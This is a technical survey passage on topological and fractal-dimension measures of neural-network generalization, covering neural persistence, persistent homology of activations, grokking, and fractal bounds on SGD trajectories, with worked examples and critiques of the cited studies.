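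Their argument for the role of variance starts from a bound. Pick any neuron as the root of the spanning tree and match every other neuron with the tree edge that leads to it from the root. That edge cannot be stronger than the neuron's strongest edge. The lifetime is therefore at least 1 minus the strength of the strongest edge, which gives

neural persistence ≥ √( Σ over all neurons of (1 − strongest edge)² ).

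On 10,000 simulated matrices, the normalized value was on average 0.004 above this bound, so neural persistence is close to a summary of each neuron's strongest weight. When the scaled weights have a small variance, which in practice goes with a small mean, even a typical neuron's strongest weight is small, and neural persistence is high.

To test this on trained networks, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys spatial concentration but leaves the variance unchanged. Shuffling changed neural persistence a lot in linear classifiers, which have a single layer. In networks with two to four layers, it made a statistically detectable difference in the first layer in 60 of 72 settings, and never in later layers. Apart from concentration, variance explains almost all of the differences in neural persistence. Among 20 networks that differed only in their random initialization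 and the order of the data, the logarithm of the variance accounted for between 93% and almost 100% of the variation in neural persistence, depending on the architecture.

Variance also worked in place of the topological measure for early stopping, with training running about two epochs longer on average and test accuracy slightly higher. Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with the original code, and suspected that differences in the trained models were the cause. For deep, fully connected networks, then, variance does as well as the topological measure and can be computed in one pass through the weights.

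Their alternative, deep graph persistence, considers the whole network at once. It first standardizes the weights of each layer, which removes most of the influence of variance. For each pair of an input and an output neuron, it then finds the strength of the weakest edge on every path between them and keeps the largest of these values. For example, if one path has edge strengths 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.6, the pair gets 0.5. Finally, it applies the same spanning-tree calculation to the resulting table of inputs and outputs.

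Deep graph persistence was no better than neural persistence or variance for early stopping. It did better at detecting corrupted images, in a version that multiplies each weight by the activation that flows into it. Given 100 CIFAR-10 images, some with added Gaussian noise, it detected the corruption in 51% of cases, compared with 19% for a method based on the network's output probabilities and 38% for the best competing method based on activations. It did worse than that competitor on blurred CIFAR-10 images and worse than the baselines on rotation and zoom. None of these tests involves the generalization gap, and Girrbach and colleagues concluded that it remains unclear whether the weights alone are enough to assess generalization.

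### Replacing the validation set

In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) also use only the weights, but they measure how much the weights' topology changes during training. They turn the network into a directed graph, reversing an edge when its weight is negative, and compute persistent homology up to dimension 3. After every training step, they measure the distance between the new persistence diagram (the plot of births against deaths) and the previous one. They then correlate the running total of these distances with validation accuracy.

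Their text gives all the mean correlations as above 0.8. Their table has only three of six above that level:

| Data | Fully connected network | Fully connected layers on fixed convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.89 | not tested |
| Reuters (news texts) | 0.62 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Even the high correlations are weak evidence. A running total of distances can only rise, and validation accuracy also rises during most of training, so the two would correlate whatever the distances were. For example, if accuracy over 20 checkpoints followed the curve 1 − e^(−t/5), its correlation with the checkpoint number t would be 0.90, about as high as the best value in the table. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues did not compare their measure with such a counter or with the distance the weights had moved. They also did not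 build a model that predicts accuracy, which a researcher would need to estimate how accurate a network is. The experiments used small networks and took about seven days on a machine with two graphics processors.

### Neurons as points

Activations depend on data as well as weights, so they may reveal more about how a network treats its inputs. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2020) treats each neuron as a point and records its activation on every training example. Two neurons are close when their activations are strongly correlated, whether or not an edge connects them in the network. In a convolutional layer, each point represents a whole filter, and its activation is the filter's average output. This keeps the number of points below about 10,000, and the computation for VGG16, a standard image network, took just over five minutes on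 one processor.

They then compute the persistent homology of loops and reduce it to two averages. The life is the average lifetime, and the midlife is the average of the point halfway between birth and death. A linear regression estimates the gap:

estimated gap = c₁ · life + c₂ · midlife + c₃.

Subtracting the predicted gap from the training accuracy gives an estimate of the test accuracy. They fitted the constants separately for each architecture, using networks whose gap they had measured with a test set. These networks were trained for image classification, recognition of facial muscle movements, and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. They varied the learning rate and trained on 30%, 50% or 100% of the available data to produce a wider range of gaps.

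Life had an average correlation of −0.76 with the gap, and midlife had 0.82, so loops tended to form at shorter distances and last longer in networks with a small gap. For networks left out of the fit, the regression's average error was 8.45 percentage points for image classification, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for segmentation. A test set of 10,000 images is more accurate, with a standard error of at most 0.5 points, although the paper describes the regression as being as accurate as a labeled test set. The errors could be much larger when a whole data set was left out. For a network with four convolutional layers, the average error was 22.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 21.8 on ImageNet.

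Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues objected that the errors are too large for practical use and that fitting the regression requires at least part of the test data the method is supposed to replace. Another problem is that the training procedure lowered the learning rate when performance on held-out data stopped changing, so those data had already influenced the networks. Corneanu and colleagues also reported no simple baseline, such as weight norm or the size of the training set, which they varied in order to vary the gap. The correlations could therefore come from any property that changes when a network sees less data.

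### The 2020 competition

A fairer test needs a common set of networks and a score that controls for hyperparameters. The 2020 NeurIPS competition on predicting generalization, for which Alexiev built the fractal measure of decision boundaries, offered both. Each of its eight tasks consists of networks trained on a single data set, with different architectures and generalization gaps. An entry is a program that takes a network and its training data and returns a number, which the organizers scored by conditional mutual information.

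The three winning teams all used data or internal representations rather than a theoretical bound. One measured how tightly each class's representations cluster relative to the distance between classes. One tested whether a network's predictions stay the same when the training images are changed, and one computed properties of a graph built from internal representations.

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, applied a refined version of the activation method to the two tasks that were public from the start. One contains 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, with two to six layers each of the convolutional and fully connected kinds. The other contains 54 networks of a design called network in network, trained on photographs of house numbers. The distance between two neurons is

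d = 1 − |correlation of their activations|,

so two neurons that always move in opposite directions count as identical. This is not a true distance. If the activation patterns of three neurons, after centering, point at 0°, 45° and 90°, then d is 0.29 between neighbors but 1 between the outer two, which is more than the 0.58 for going through the middle. The Vietoris–Rips construction does not need the triangle inequality, and the formula √(1 − (1 − d)²) gives a version that satisfies it. Both versions produce the same sequence of complexes at different scales. The lifetimes differ, however, so a regression on average lifetimes depends on the choice.

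The full computation takes time that grows faster than the cube of the number of neurons, so they sample neurons, giving those with high activations a higher chance of selection, then compute the summaries for each sample and combine the results. They tried eleven combinations of summaries, including averages and standard deviations of births, deaths, lifetimes and midlives, the ten longest lifetimes, and an entropy that is high when many features have similar lifetimes. The plain averages and standard deviations predicted the gap best.

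Ballester and colleagues fitted linear models to these summaries and to the measures from the three winning teams. They found the topological summaries competitive with the winners' measures, which are a harder baseline than weight norm. The linear models need networks with known gaps to fit their coefficients, which the competition's score does not require, so this result is not equivalent to winning the competition. In their plots of the gap against the summaries, the networks also cluster by depth. Some of the predictive power may therefore come from depth, which is known from the architecture and correlated with the gap by itself in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

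### A theorem about connected representations

One of the measures of internal representations is supported by a theorem. *Topologically Densified Distributions* (Hofer, Graf and colleagues, 2020) studies the vector of activations that a network passes to its last, linear layer. For a given class, let Q be the distribution of this vector over fresh inputs from the class. The condition is that if we draw b independent points from Q and join any two within distance β of each other, the resulting graph is connected with probability at least c. When it is connected, every component in the points' persistent homology has a lifetime of at most β, except the one that never dies.

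The theorem turns this condition into a statement about where the probability lies. Let M be any region that contains a share p of the class's probability, and let q be the probability of falling farther than ℓβ from M, for a whole number ℓ. Suppose a sample has a point in M and a point beyond that distance. If the sample is connected, a chain of steps no longer than β leads from one to the other, and at least ℓ points of the chain must lie in the zone in between. A sample with fewer than ℓ points in that zone is therefore disconnected. The probability of drawing such a sample is

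Σ b!/(u! v! w!) · p^u · q^v · (1 − p − q)^w,

where u points fall in M, v fall beyond the distance and w fall in between. The sum runs over all combinations with u ≥ 1, v ≥ 1, w ≤ ℓ − 1 and u + v + w = b. By the condition, this sum is at most 1 − c, which limits how large q can be.

Suppose that samples of 16 points are connected 95% of the time and that M contains half of the class's probability. Solving for q shows that at most 33% of the class lies farther than β from M, 4.4% farther than 5β, and 0.3% farther than 15β. A condition on small samples therefore implies that nearly all of the class's probability lies near M. The proof requires only independent draws and the connectivity condition, with no assumptions about the network, the dimension or the shape of Q.

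The theorem does not bound the generalization gap or the error. A network that maps every input to the same point satisfies the condition for every class, with arbitrarily small β, but cannot tell the classes apart. Bounding the error would also require the region within ℓβ of M to lie entirely on the correct side of the classifier's boundary. The error on that class would then be at most q, but the theorem does not constrain the boundary.

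The condition also applies to new inputs, but training can enforce it only on the training examples. Hofer and colleagues encourage it with a penalty on the lifetimes within groups of training examples from one class. A network with enough capacity could keep the penalty low by packing the training examples together while scattering new ones. The evidence against this is empirical. Networks trained with the penalty on small sets of images had better test accuracy.

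### Simplification through the layers

If a network gathers each class into one connected cluster at its last layer, the topology of the data must become simpler as it passes through the layers. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this for data with two classes. They computed the Betti numbers of each class at every layer, using simulated shapes and low-dimensional versions of real data sets such as MNIST. However complicated a class's shape was at the input, it nearly always ended up with one component and no holes. The Betti numbers fell faster with ReLU than with the smooth activation function tanh, which is consistent with the fact that ReLU can merge distinct points and tanh cannot. Deep networks spread the simplification over their layers, while shallow ones did most of it near the end.

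All of these networks classified the training data perfectly and had almost no error on new data. The study included no networks with a large generalization gap for comparison, so it describes only what successful networks do. A network that has memorized random labels must also separate its training classes by the last layer, so simplification of the training data alone is unlikely to distinguish a network that generalizes from one that does not.

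Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet18, an image network with skip connections, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They computed the components and loops formed by the activations in the layer before the output. The networks simplified the topology of both training images and unseen test images, but not of images from outside the training distribution, such as letters given to the digit network. The topological features of these images had longer lifetimes on average than those of the training or test images.

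This comparison is between sets of inputs to the same network. It suggests a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a measure of the generalization gap has to rank different networks, which would require comparing many networks with different gaps. Even then, simple topology on the test set would not guarantee a small gap, because a network can misplace a cat's image in the middle of its dog cluster without adding a component or a hole.

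### Grokking and noisy labels

Grokking is a late, sudden rise in test accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training data. It is useful for studying topological measures because training accuracy stays near 100% while the generalization gap collapses, so changes in a measure cannot come from a better fit to the training data. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers and fully connected networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p, with p = 113, 149 or 197. Each network was trained on 20% to 30% of all pairs of numbers and tested on the rest.

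The network learns a vector, called an embedding, for each number from 0 to p − 1, which gives a set of p points. Addition modulo p wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a natural solution is to arrange the numbers in circles, which persistent homology can detect as long-lived loops. For the transformer with p = 197, the longest loop lifetime stayed near 0.08 while the network memorized its training pairs, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when test accuracy rose. This happened around step 15,000 to 20,000 when the network trained on 30% of the pairs, and around step 35,000 to 45,000 when it trained on 20%.

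Tang and colleagues compared their measures with two more specialized tools. Fourier analysis of the embeddings showed that a few frequencies came to dominate, which also indicates circles. At the same time, an estimate of the local dimension of the activations fell from between 20 and 25 to about 5. Tang and colleagues did not compare their measures with weight norm, which might have signaled the transition just as well. Because they centered and normalized the points before computing homology, the overall size of the embeddings cannot by itself explain the longer loops. A later section discusses the sharpness dimension, another way to study grokking.

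They then replaced part of the training labels with random ones. The transformer still generalized when up to 10% of the labels were permuted, and the longest loop lifetime in its first layer had a rank correlation of up to 0.81 with test accuracy during training. With 20% permuted, the network only memorized, and the correlations nearly vanished. The 2021 study of validation accuracy lacks this control, which rules out a measure that simply grows with training time. In the fully connected networks, the deepest layers kept clear correlations even with half of the labels permuted, and lost them only when all labels were permuted.

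The sum of all loop lifetimes was less reliable than some other summaries because its correlation with test accuracy changed sign between networks. With 10% of the labels permuted, the correlation was 0.71 in the transformer's first layer and −0.73 in the last hidden layer of the fully connected network. Predicting the generalization gap from this sum would therefore require knowing in advance which sign applies to the architecture.

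The timing also limits its use as an early warning. In Tang and colleagues' transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps (two saved checkpoints) before the topology did. In their fully connected networks, the two changed at about the same time. On MNIST, where the classes have no circular arrangement, the longest loop lifetime rose gradually and no single loop dominated. The clear signal in modular addition thus seems to depend on the solution having a simple shape that researchers know beforehand.

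## Bounds from the fractal dimension of the training trajectory

The covering argument for infinite sets of models works for any bounded set of weight vectors. Researchers have applied it to the training trajectory, which may need far fewer balls to cover than the whole weight space. The final network belongs to the trajectory, so a bound on the worst-case generalization gap over the trajectory also holds for the final network.

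Most of this work concerns stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step, SGD picks a random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights against it by the learning rate times the gradient. Leroux and colleagues observe that almost all the resulting bounds have the same form:

worst-case gap ≲ √( (complexity of the trajectory + its dependence on the training data + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

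where ≲ leaves out constants and smaller terms. In the bounds from 2020 to 2023, the complexity term is a fractal dimension.

### Box-counting dimension

The box-counting dimension of a set describes how fast its covering number N_r grows as the radius r of the balls shrinks. A line segment needs a number of balls proportional to 1/r, so halving r doubles the number. A filled square needs a number proportional to 1/r², so halving r quadruples it. The exponent is the dimension:

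D = limit of ln N_r / ln(1/r) as r goes to 0.

If the ratio keeps fluctuating, the upper box dimension is the largest value that it keeps approaching. The theorems use this version.

D need not be a whole number. The middle-third Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After k rounds, 2^k pieces of length 3^(−k) remain, so dividing r by 3 doubles the number of balls needed to cover the set, and D = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

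### From covering number to dimension

The earlier covering bound assumed that the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two weight vectors. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For a loss between 0 and B and a bounded set of weight vectors that does not depend on the training data, the bound is a rounding cost of 2Lr plus

B √( (ln(2N_r) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where the 2 before N_r extends the bound to gaps in either direction. Now choose r = 1/(L√n). The rounding costs 2/√n, and ln(1/r) equals ½ ln(nL²). If D is above 0, the definition of dimension implies that ln N_r ≤ 2D ln(1/r) once r is small enough. The factor 2 is a safety margin, since the ratio in the definition reaches D only in the limit. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most D ln(nL²). For large n, this term outgrows the rounding cost and the ln 2, and a larger constant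 absorbs both:

worst-case gap ≤ B √( (2D ln(nL²) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) proved the bound in this form in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*. With n = 50,000, L = 1 and B = 1, and without the small δ term, it equals √(2D · 10.82 / 50,000). For a set of dimension D = 2, the bound is about 0.03. A network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs has 278,800 weights, not counting biases. Any solid region of its weight space has dimension 278,800, so the bound is about 11, which is vacuous. The Lipschitz constant L matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Raising L from 1 to a million raises the bound for dimension 2 only from 0.03 to about 0.06.

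The weak point is the requirement that the radius be "small enough". The covering number at a given radius depends on the size of the set, but the dimension does not. For n = 50,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.0045. A straight line of length 1,000 has dimension 1 and needs about 112,000 balls of that radius, so ln N_r is 11.6, which exceeds the proof's limit of 10.8. The bound holds for this line once n is larger, but Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the required n in advance.

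### Heavy-tailed noise and the theorems of 2020

To use this bound, Şimşekli and colleagues needed a trajectory with a known dimension, so they replaced SGD with a random process in continuous time. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Many earlier models assumed that this noise is Gaussian, which makes the random part of the path a Brownian motion. Experiments on neural networks had instead found heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

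Stable distributions cover both cases through a tail index β between 0 and 2. At β = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. Below 2, the variance is infinite and the probability of a value larger than x falls only like x^(−β). Şimşekli and colleagues modeled SGD as a Feller process, a random process whose future depends on its past only through its current position. Their model combines a drift down the gradient with Gaussian and stable noise, and near some point it behaves like a process with independent random steps.

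The tail index β of a stable process determines the dimension of its path, by a scaling argument. In time t, the process typically moves a distance of about t^(1/β), so it takes a time of about r^β to leave a ball of radius r. A path of duration 1 therefore passes through about r^(−β) such balls, which gives it dimension β as long as the space has at least two dimensions. A Brownian path (β = 2), for example, has dimension 2 however many weights the network has. Heavier tails mean a smaller β and therefore a smaller bound.

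The known results for these processes concern the Hausdorff dimension, which allows covers with pieces of different sizes. Its definition uses the smallest possible sum of the pieces' diameters, each raised to a power s, over all covers of the set by pieces of diameter below r. As r goes to 0, this sum tends to infinity for small s and to 0 for large s, and the Hausdorff dimension is the value of s at which the limit switches. It never exceeds the box dimension but can be much smaller. For example, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have Hausdorff dimension 0, because they can be listed and covered by intervals that shrink fast enough along the list to make the sum arbitrarily small for any s > 0. Their box dimension is 1, because balls of equal size that cover them must cover the entire interval.

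The covering argument uses balls of a single radius, so it needs the box dimension. To relate this to the Hausdorff dimension, Şimşekli and colleagues assumed that the set is Ahlfors regular. This means that a finite mass can be spread over the set so that, for some constants a, b, s > 0, every ball of small radius r centered in the set has mass between a·r^s and b·r^s. Both dimensions then equal s.

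Their first theorem makes these assumptions:

- The loss lies between 0 and B and has Lipschitz constant L.
- The random choices of the algorithm are independent of the training data.
- Every trajectory has Hausdorff dimension at most d_H.
- The union of the trajectories from all possible training sets has finite diameter and is Ahlfors regular.
- There are only countably many possible examples.

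For large enough n, the worst-case gap over the trajectory is then at most B √( (2 d_H ln(nL²) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The proof avoids the dependence on the training data by covering the union of the trajectories from all training sets, which is the same whichever training set is used. The last assumption, that there are countably many examples, makes the number of training sets countable too, and the Hausdorff dimension of a countable union is the largest dimension among its members. Box dimension lacks this property. For example, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have box dimension 1, although each point has dimension 0. Similarly, infinitely many thin paths could come arbitrarily close to every point of a solid region, and their union would then have a box dimension equal to the number of weights. The regularity assumption excludes this case. Şimşekli and colleagues note that the two dimensions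 agree for stable processes, but this applies to a single path, not to the union.

Their second theorem uses the dimension of the actual trajectory and doesn't need countably many examples. It keeps the assumptions on the loss and on the finite diameter, requires regularity of each trajectory, and adds a condition on dependence. Let A be any event that concerns training errors, and C any event that concerns which balls of a fixed grid the trajectory touches. For some constant M ≥ 1,

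probability of A and C together ≤ M · probability of A · probability of C.

M = 1 means independence. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case gap ≤ 2B √( ((D + 1) ln²(nL²) + ln(7M/δ)) / n ),

where D is the dimension of the trajectory. With dimension 2, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, and the other numbers as before, the bound is about 0.17. Şimşekli and colleagues admit that the condition on M is hard to verify in practice. The version published at the NeurIPS conference also contained a mistake in the statement and proof of this theorem, which they later corrected.

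One experiment tested the link between the tail index β and the generalization gap in a case where the trajectory does not depend on the data. The ten weights of a logistic regression model moved along simulated stable processes, and random training sets were drawn from a population of 100,000 points. The worst-case gap fell as β fell, for every training set size tested. For real networks, the argument also requires the process to be a good approximation of SGD.

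### The stationary distribution of SGD

In *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Camuto, Deligiannidis, Şimşekli and colleagues criticized this approximation because guaranteeing that a continuous process stays close to SGD typically requires unrealistically small learning rates. The 2020 bounds also do not show how the gap depends on the learning rate, the batch size or the data. Camuto and colleagues instead treated each SGD step as a random choice among finitely many maps, one for each batch.

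In their simplest example, a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w. With a batch of one example and a learning rate of 2/3, each step moves w to either w/3 or w/3 + 2/3. If w starts between 0 and 1, the first step puts it in the left or right third of the interval, and after k steps it lies in one of the 2^k pieces that remain after k rounds of building the Cantor set. In the long run, the distribution of w lies on the Cantor set. The dimension of this limiting set depends on the learning rate. At 0.9, each step shrinks distances by a factor of 10, and the dimension is ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30. At 1/2 or below, the two possible steps together reach every point of the interval, and the dimension is 1.

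Their theorem bounds the gap of one weight vector drawn from the stationary distribution, the distribution that the weights approach after infinitely many steps. Leaving out the dependence on the data, the gap is at most of order

√( (D ln² n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for large n, where D is the smallest Hausdorff dimension of any set that contains all of the distribution's probability.

The theorem assumes that the steps shrink distances on average, meaning that the mean logarithm of their Lipschitz constants is negative. It also assumes a regularity condition on the stationary distribution. The quadratic example satisfies the first assumption, but that assumption is demanding for neural networks because at least one batch must produce a map that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor. Such a map has exactly one fixed point, so the loss on that batch has only one point where the gradient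 is zero. A network's loss usually has more than one minimum, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights turns one minimum into another.

### Persistent homology dimension

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, dropped the Feller process and Ahlfors regularity assumptions and used the persistent homology dimension. For a finite set of points, the lifetime sum E_α is the sum of the minimum spanning tree's edge lengths, each raised to the power α. The persistent homology dimension of a set is the smallest α above which a single constant bounds E_α for all its finite subsets.

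For m + 1 evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1, the minimum spanning tree has m edges of length 1/m, so E_α = m^(1−α). This grows without limit when α < 1. At α = 0.5, for example, it is 10 with 100 edges and 100 with 10,000 edges. At α = 1, E_α is at most 1 for every finite subset of the segment, so the dimension is 1. For a square grid of m points in a unit square, the tree has about m edges of length about 1/√m, so E_α is about m^(1−α/2), which stops growing at α = 2.

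These values match the box dimension. Kozma, Lotker and Stupp proved in *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension* that this holds for every metric space. The first half of their proof assumes that α is below the upper box dimension. For some small radii r, the set then contains N disjoint balls of radius r, with N·r^α as large as one likes. The centres are at least r apart, so every edge of their spanning tree has length at least r. This makes E_α at least (N − 1)·r^α, so no constant bounds it.

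The other half uses a tree built by starting from one point and repeatedly adding the point nearest to the tree. Each edge longer than r has a ball of radius r/3 around the point it added. These balls cannot overlap, because two overlapping balls would have centres less than r apart, and the later point would have joined the tree through a shorter edge. The number of edges longer than r is therefore at most the number of disjoint balls of radius r/3 with centres in the set. For any a above the box dimension, this is at most c/r^a for some constant c. If the set is scaled to have diameter 1, the edges can be grouped by length, with group k holding lengths between 2^(−k−1) and 2^(−k). Group k has at most c·2^(a(k+1)) edges, and each adds at most 2^(−αk) to E_α. When α is above a, the group totals are bounded by a geometric series whose finite sum does not depend on the number of points.

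Schweinhart (2018), in *Persistent Homology and the Upper Box Dimension*, defined a similar dimension for loops and higher-dimensional holes, using their lifetimes in place of edge lengths. It agrees with the box dimension only under extra conditions, such as for subsets of the plane with box dimension above 1.5. The generalization bounds use only connected components.

Birdal and colleagues observed that the proof of the second theorem from 2020 already works with the box dimension, and that regularity only converts it into the Hausdorff dimension. By Kozma and colleagues' theorem, the persistent homology dimension can take the place of the box dimension without any such condition. Their result assumes that the trajectory is a compact set (closed and bounded), that the loss lies between 0 and B and has Lipschitz constant L, and that the dependence condition with constant M holds. For large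 enough n, the worst-case gap is then at most

2B √( ((D_PH + 1) ln²(nL²) + ln(7M/δ)) / n ),

where D_PH is the persistent homology dimension of the trajectory.

The bound replaces D in the 2020 formula with a number equal to it, so it is no tighter. It does rest on weaker assumptions, and E_α requires only the distances between weight vectors, which gives a direct way to estimate the dimension. Birdal and colleagues describe their approach as free of additional geometrical or statistical assumptions on the training dynamics. This is accurate for the geometry, but their result still contains M, which is a statistical assumption.

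### Loss-based distance

All of these bounds for trajectories need a finite Lipschitz constant, which neural networks generally do not have. Consider a network of ten layers with one unit each, whose output is the product of the input and ten weights. If the input and all the weights equal 2, changing one weight by 0.01 changes the output by 10.24. If the weights equal 3 and the input is still 2, the same change in one weight changes the output by about 394, and this effect has no upper limit as the weights grow. Restricting the weights to a bounded region makes the constant finite, but it can still grow exponentially with depth, according to results cited in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli, 2023).

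Euclidean distance also ignores what the network does. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by 10, along with its bias, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The two weight vectors can be far apart although they describe the same classifier. Dupuis and colleagues therefore measure distance through the losses on the training examples:

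ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) · Σ |loss(w, z_i) − loss(w′, z_i)|.

Suppose w has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on three examples, and w′ has losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance between them is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.17. The rescaled ReLU networks are at distance 0. This distance is a pseudo-metric, meaning that distinct points can be at distance 0. Dupuis and colleagues proved that the persistent homology dimension still equals the upper box dimension in this case, so spanning trees can still be used to estimate the dimension.

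The new distance makes part of the covering argument easier. If w′ is the centre nearest to w and lies within r of it, the training errors of w and w′ differ by at most r, with no Lipschitz constant. For a set of weights fixed in advance, this is sufficient, because Rademacher complexity depends only on the losses on the training examples. The theorem for this case assumes only that the loss is continuous and lies between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ − γ,

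worst-case gap ≤ 2B √( (4(D + ε) ln(1/r) + 9 ln(1/δ)) / n ) + 2r

for all r below some threshold, which depends on n, γ and ε. Here D is the box dimension under the loss-based distance, and γ and ε are any positive numbers.

A trajectory depends on the training data, so the Rademacher argument fails, and the population errors of w and w′ could differ by a large amount even when their training losses agree. Dupuis and colleagues solved this by sorting the weight vectors of the trajectory into about √n groups, each with nearly the same population error. They cover each group separately with centres from the same group. Rounding then changes the population error by at most about B/√n. Their theorem for trajectories assumes the same kind of loss, along with a technical condition that makes the choice of covers a well-defined random quantity. With probability at least 1 − δ − γ, it gives

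worst-case gap ≤ B/(√n − 1) + r + B √( (2/n) · ((D + ε) ln(2/r) + ln(√n/δ) + I) ),

again for all r below a threshold. The term I is the mutual information between the training data and the covers, which replaces ln M. It is hard to interpret, because the data determine both the trajectory and the distance that defines the covers.

A third theorem replaces I with the simpler mutual information between the data and the whole trajectory. It assumes that removing one training example moves the centres of the covers by an amount of order n^(−a), measured in loss, for some a between 0 and 3/2. The bound shrinks like n^(−a/3), which is slower than the usual 1/√n. For a = 1 and n = 50,000, this factor is 0.027, six times 1/√n. Values of a close to 3/2 nearly restore the usual rate, but the theorem then needs more data, with n at least 65,536 for a = 1.4.

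None of the three theorems gives its threshold for r. Since ln(1/r) increases as r falls, nobody could calculate the bounds without that threshold, even knowing D and the mutual information. Dupuis and colleagues also proved a lower bound for fixed sets, which depends on the dimension. Such a bound could in principle show that a large dimension forces a large gap, but they point out that theirs can be negative. For dimension 2, n = 50,000 and r = 0.0045, it is negative unless an unspecified constant exceeds about 1,000.

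The theory also does not cover classification error, the loss that people usually care about. This loss takes only the values 0 and 1, so it is not continuous. The losses on n examples can therefore form at most 2^n patterns, which makes the dimension 0 for every trajectory. In their classification experiments, Dupuis and colleagues instead computed the distance from cross-entropy, the smooth loss that classifiers usually minimize, and compared the resulting dimension with the accuracy gap. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy either, because it assumes a bounded loss and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The dimension still correlated with the gap in their experiments, but *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) later reported settings in which it did not.

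### A finite run has dimension zero

A real training run visits finitely many weight vectors. Dupuis and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of SGD after training had converged. Once r is below half the smallest distance between these vectors, each ball covers only one of them, so the covering number stays at 5,000 however small r becomes. The ratio ln N_r / ln(1/r) is then 8.5 / 23 ≈ 0.37 at r = 10^(−10) and 0.037 at r = 10^(−100), and its limit is 0. The persistent homology dimension is also 0, because a spanning tree on 5,000 points has 4,999 edges, so E_α is at most 4,999 times the α-th power of the largest distance.

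None of the theorems gives a useful bound for a finite training run. Ahlfors regularity excludes finite sets, because if a finite set has positive mass, at least one of its points does, and the mass of a ball around that point cannot shrink to 0 with its radius r. Şimşekli and colleagues suggested connecting consecutive weight vectors with straight lines to form a continuous path, but this path has finitely many segments, so its dimension is 1 for every learning rate and batch size. Birdal and colleagues' result formally allows finite sets, since they are compact, but it then gives the same value for all finite runs with the same M. This value is about 0.10 for n = 50,000, L = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

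Dupuis and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a footnote. They treated the recorded steps as an approximation to a full trajectory and argued that the persistent homology dimension depends only on finite subsets, even when the set is infinite. This argument works if the points are sampled from a known infinite set, but SGD does not define one. The same 5,000 points lie both on a curve of dimension 1 and inside a ball whose dimension is the number of weights.

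The trajectory would have Hausdorff dimension 0 even if SGD ran forever, because it would contain only countably many points. Camuto and colleagues avoid this problem by using the stationary distribution, which in their example spreads over the whole Cantor set. Their bound therefore becomes relevant only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

By 2024, the researchers who proved these theorems had accepted the objection. Andreeva and colleagues, including Birdal, Dupuis and Şimşekli, wrote that bounds based on fractal trajectories do not apply to discrete-time algorithms. They concluded that existing theory did not explain the correlation between estimated dimension and the gap seen in experiments.

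A finite run has a finite complexity, the logarithm of its number of steps. If 5,000 weight vectors did not depend on the training data, the union bound would limit their generalization gaps to about 1.1 percentage points for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, without using any geometry. This bound is the same for every run of 5,000 steps, so it can't explain why one run generalizes better than another.

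## Computing the dimension from a training run

A recorded training run is a finite set of points, so its dimension is 0, and the nonzero values that researchers report are estimates for a hypothetical infinite set. Birdal and colleagues draw increasingly large samples from the run, measure how fast the lifetime sum grows with sample size, and report the dimension of a set whose lifetime sums would grow at the same rate.

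### The procedure

The method relies on a scaling law that Schweinhart proved. Suppose that m points are independent draws from an Ahlfors regular distribution of dimension d. For any α below d, E_α then grows in proportion to m^((d−α)/d), up to constant factors. A plot of ln E_α against ln m therefore has a slope of about 1 − α/d. The studies of trajectories use α = 1, which gives

d = 1 / (1 − slope).

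Dupuis and colleagues and Tan and colleagues apply this to a network as follows:

1. Train the network until it converges. Tan and colleagues stop a classifier when it reaches 100% training accuracy, and a regression model when its training loss changes by less than 0.5% between checks 2,000 steps apart.
2. Continue training for 5,000 steps with the same settings and save the weight vector after each step. These saved vectors are the iterates.
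3. Compute the distance between every two iterates, which gives about 12.5 million distances.
4. Draw random subsamples of growing size m, up to the whole set.
5. Build a minimum spanning tree on each subsample and add up its edge lengths to get E_1.
6. Fit a straight line to ln E_1 against ln m.
7. Report 1/(1 − slope) as the dimension.

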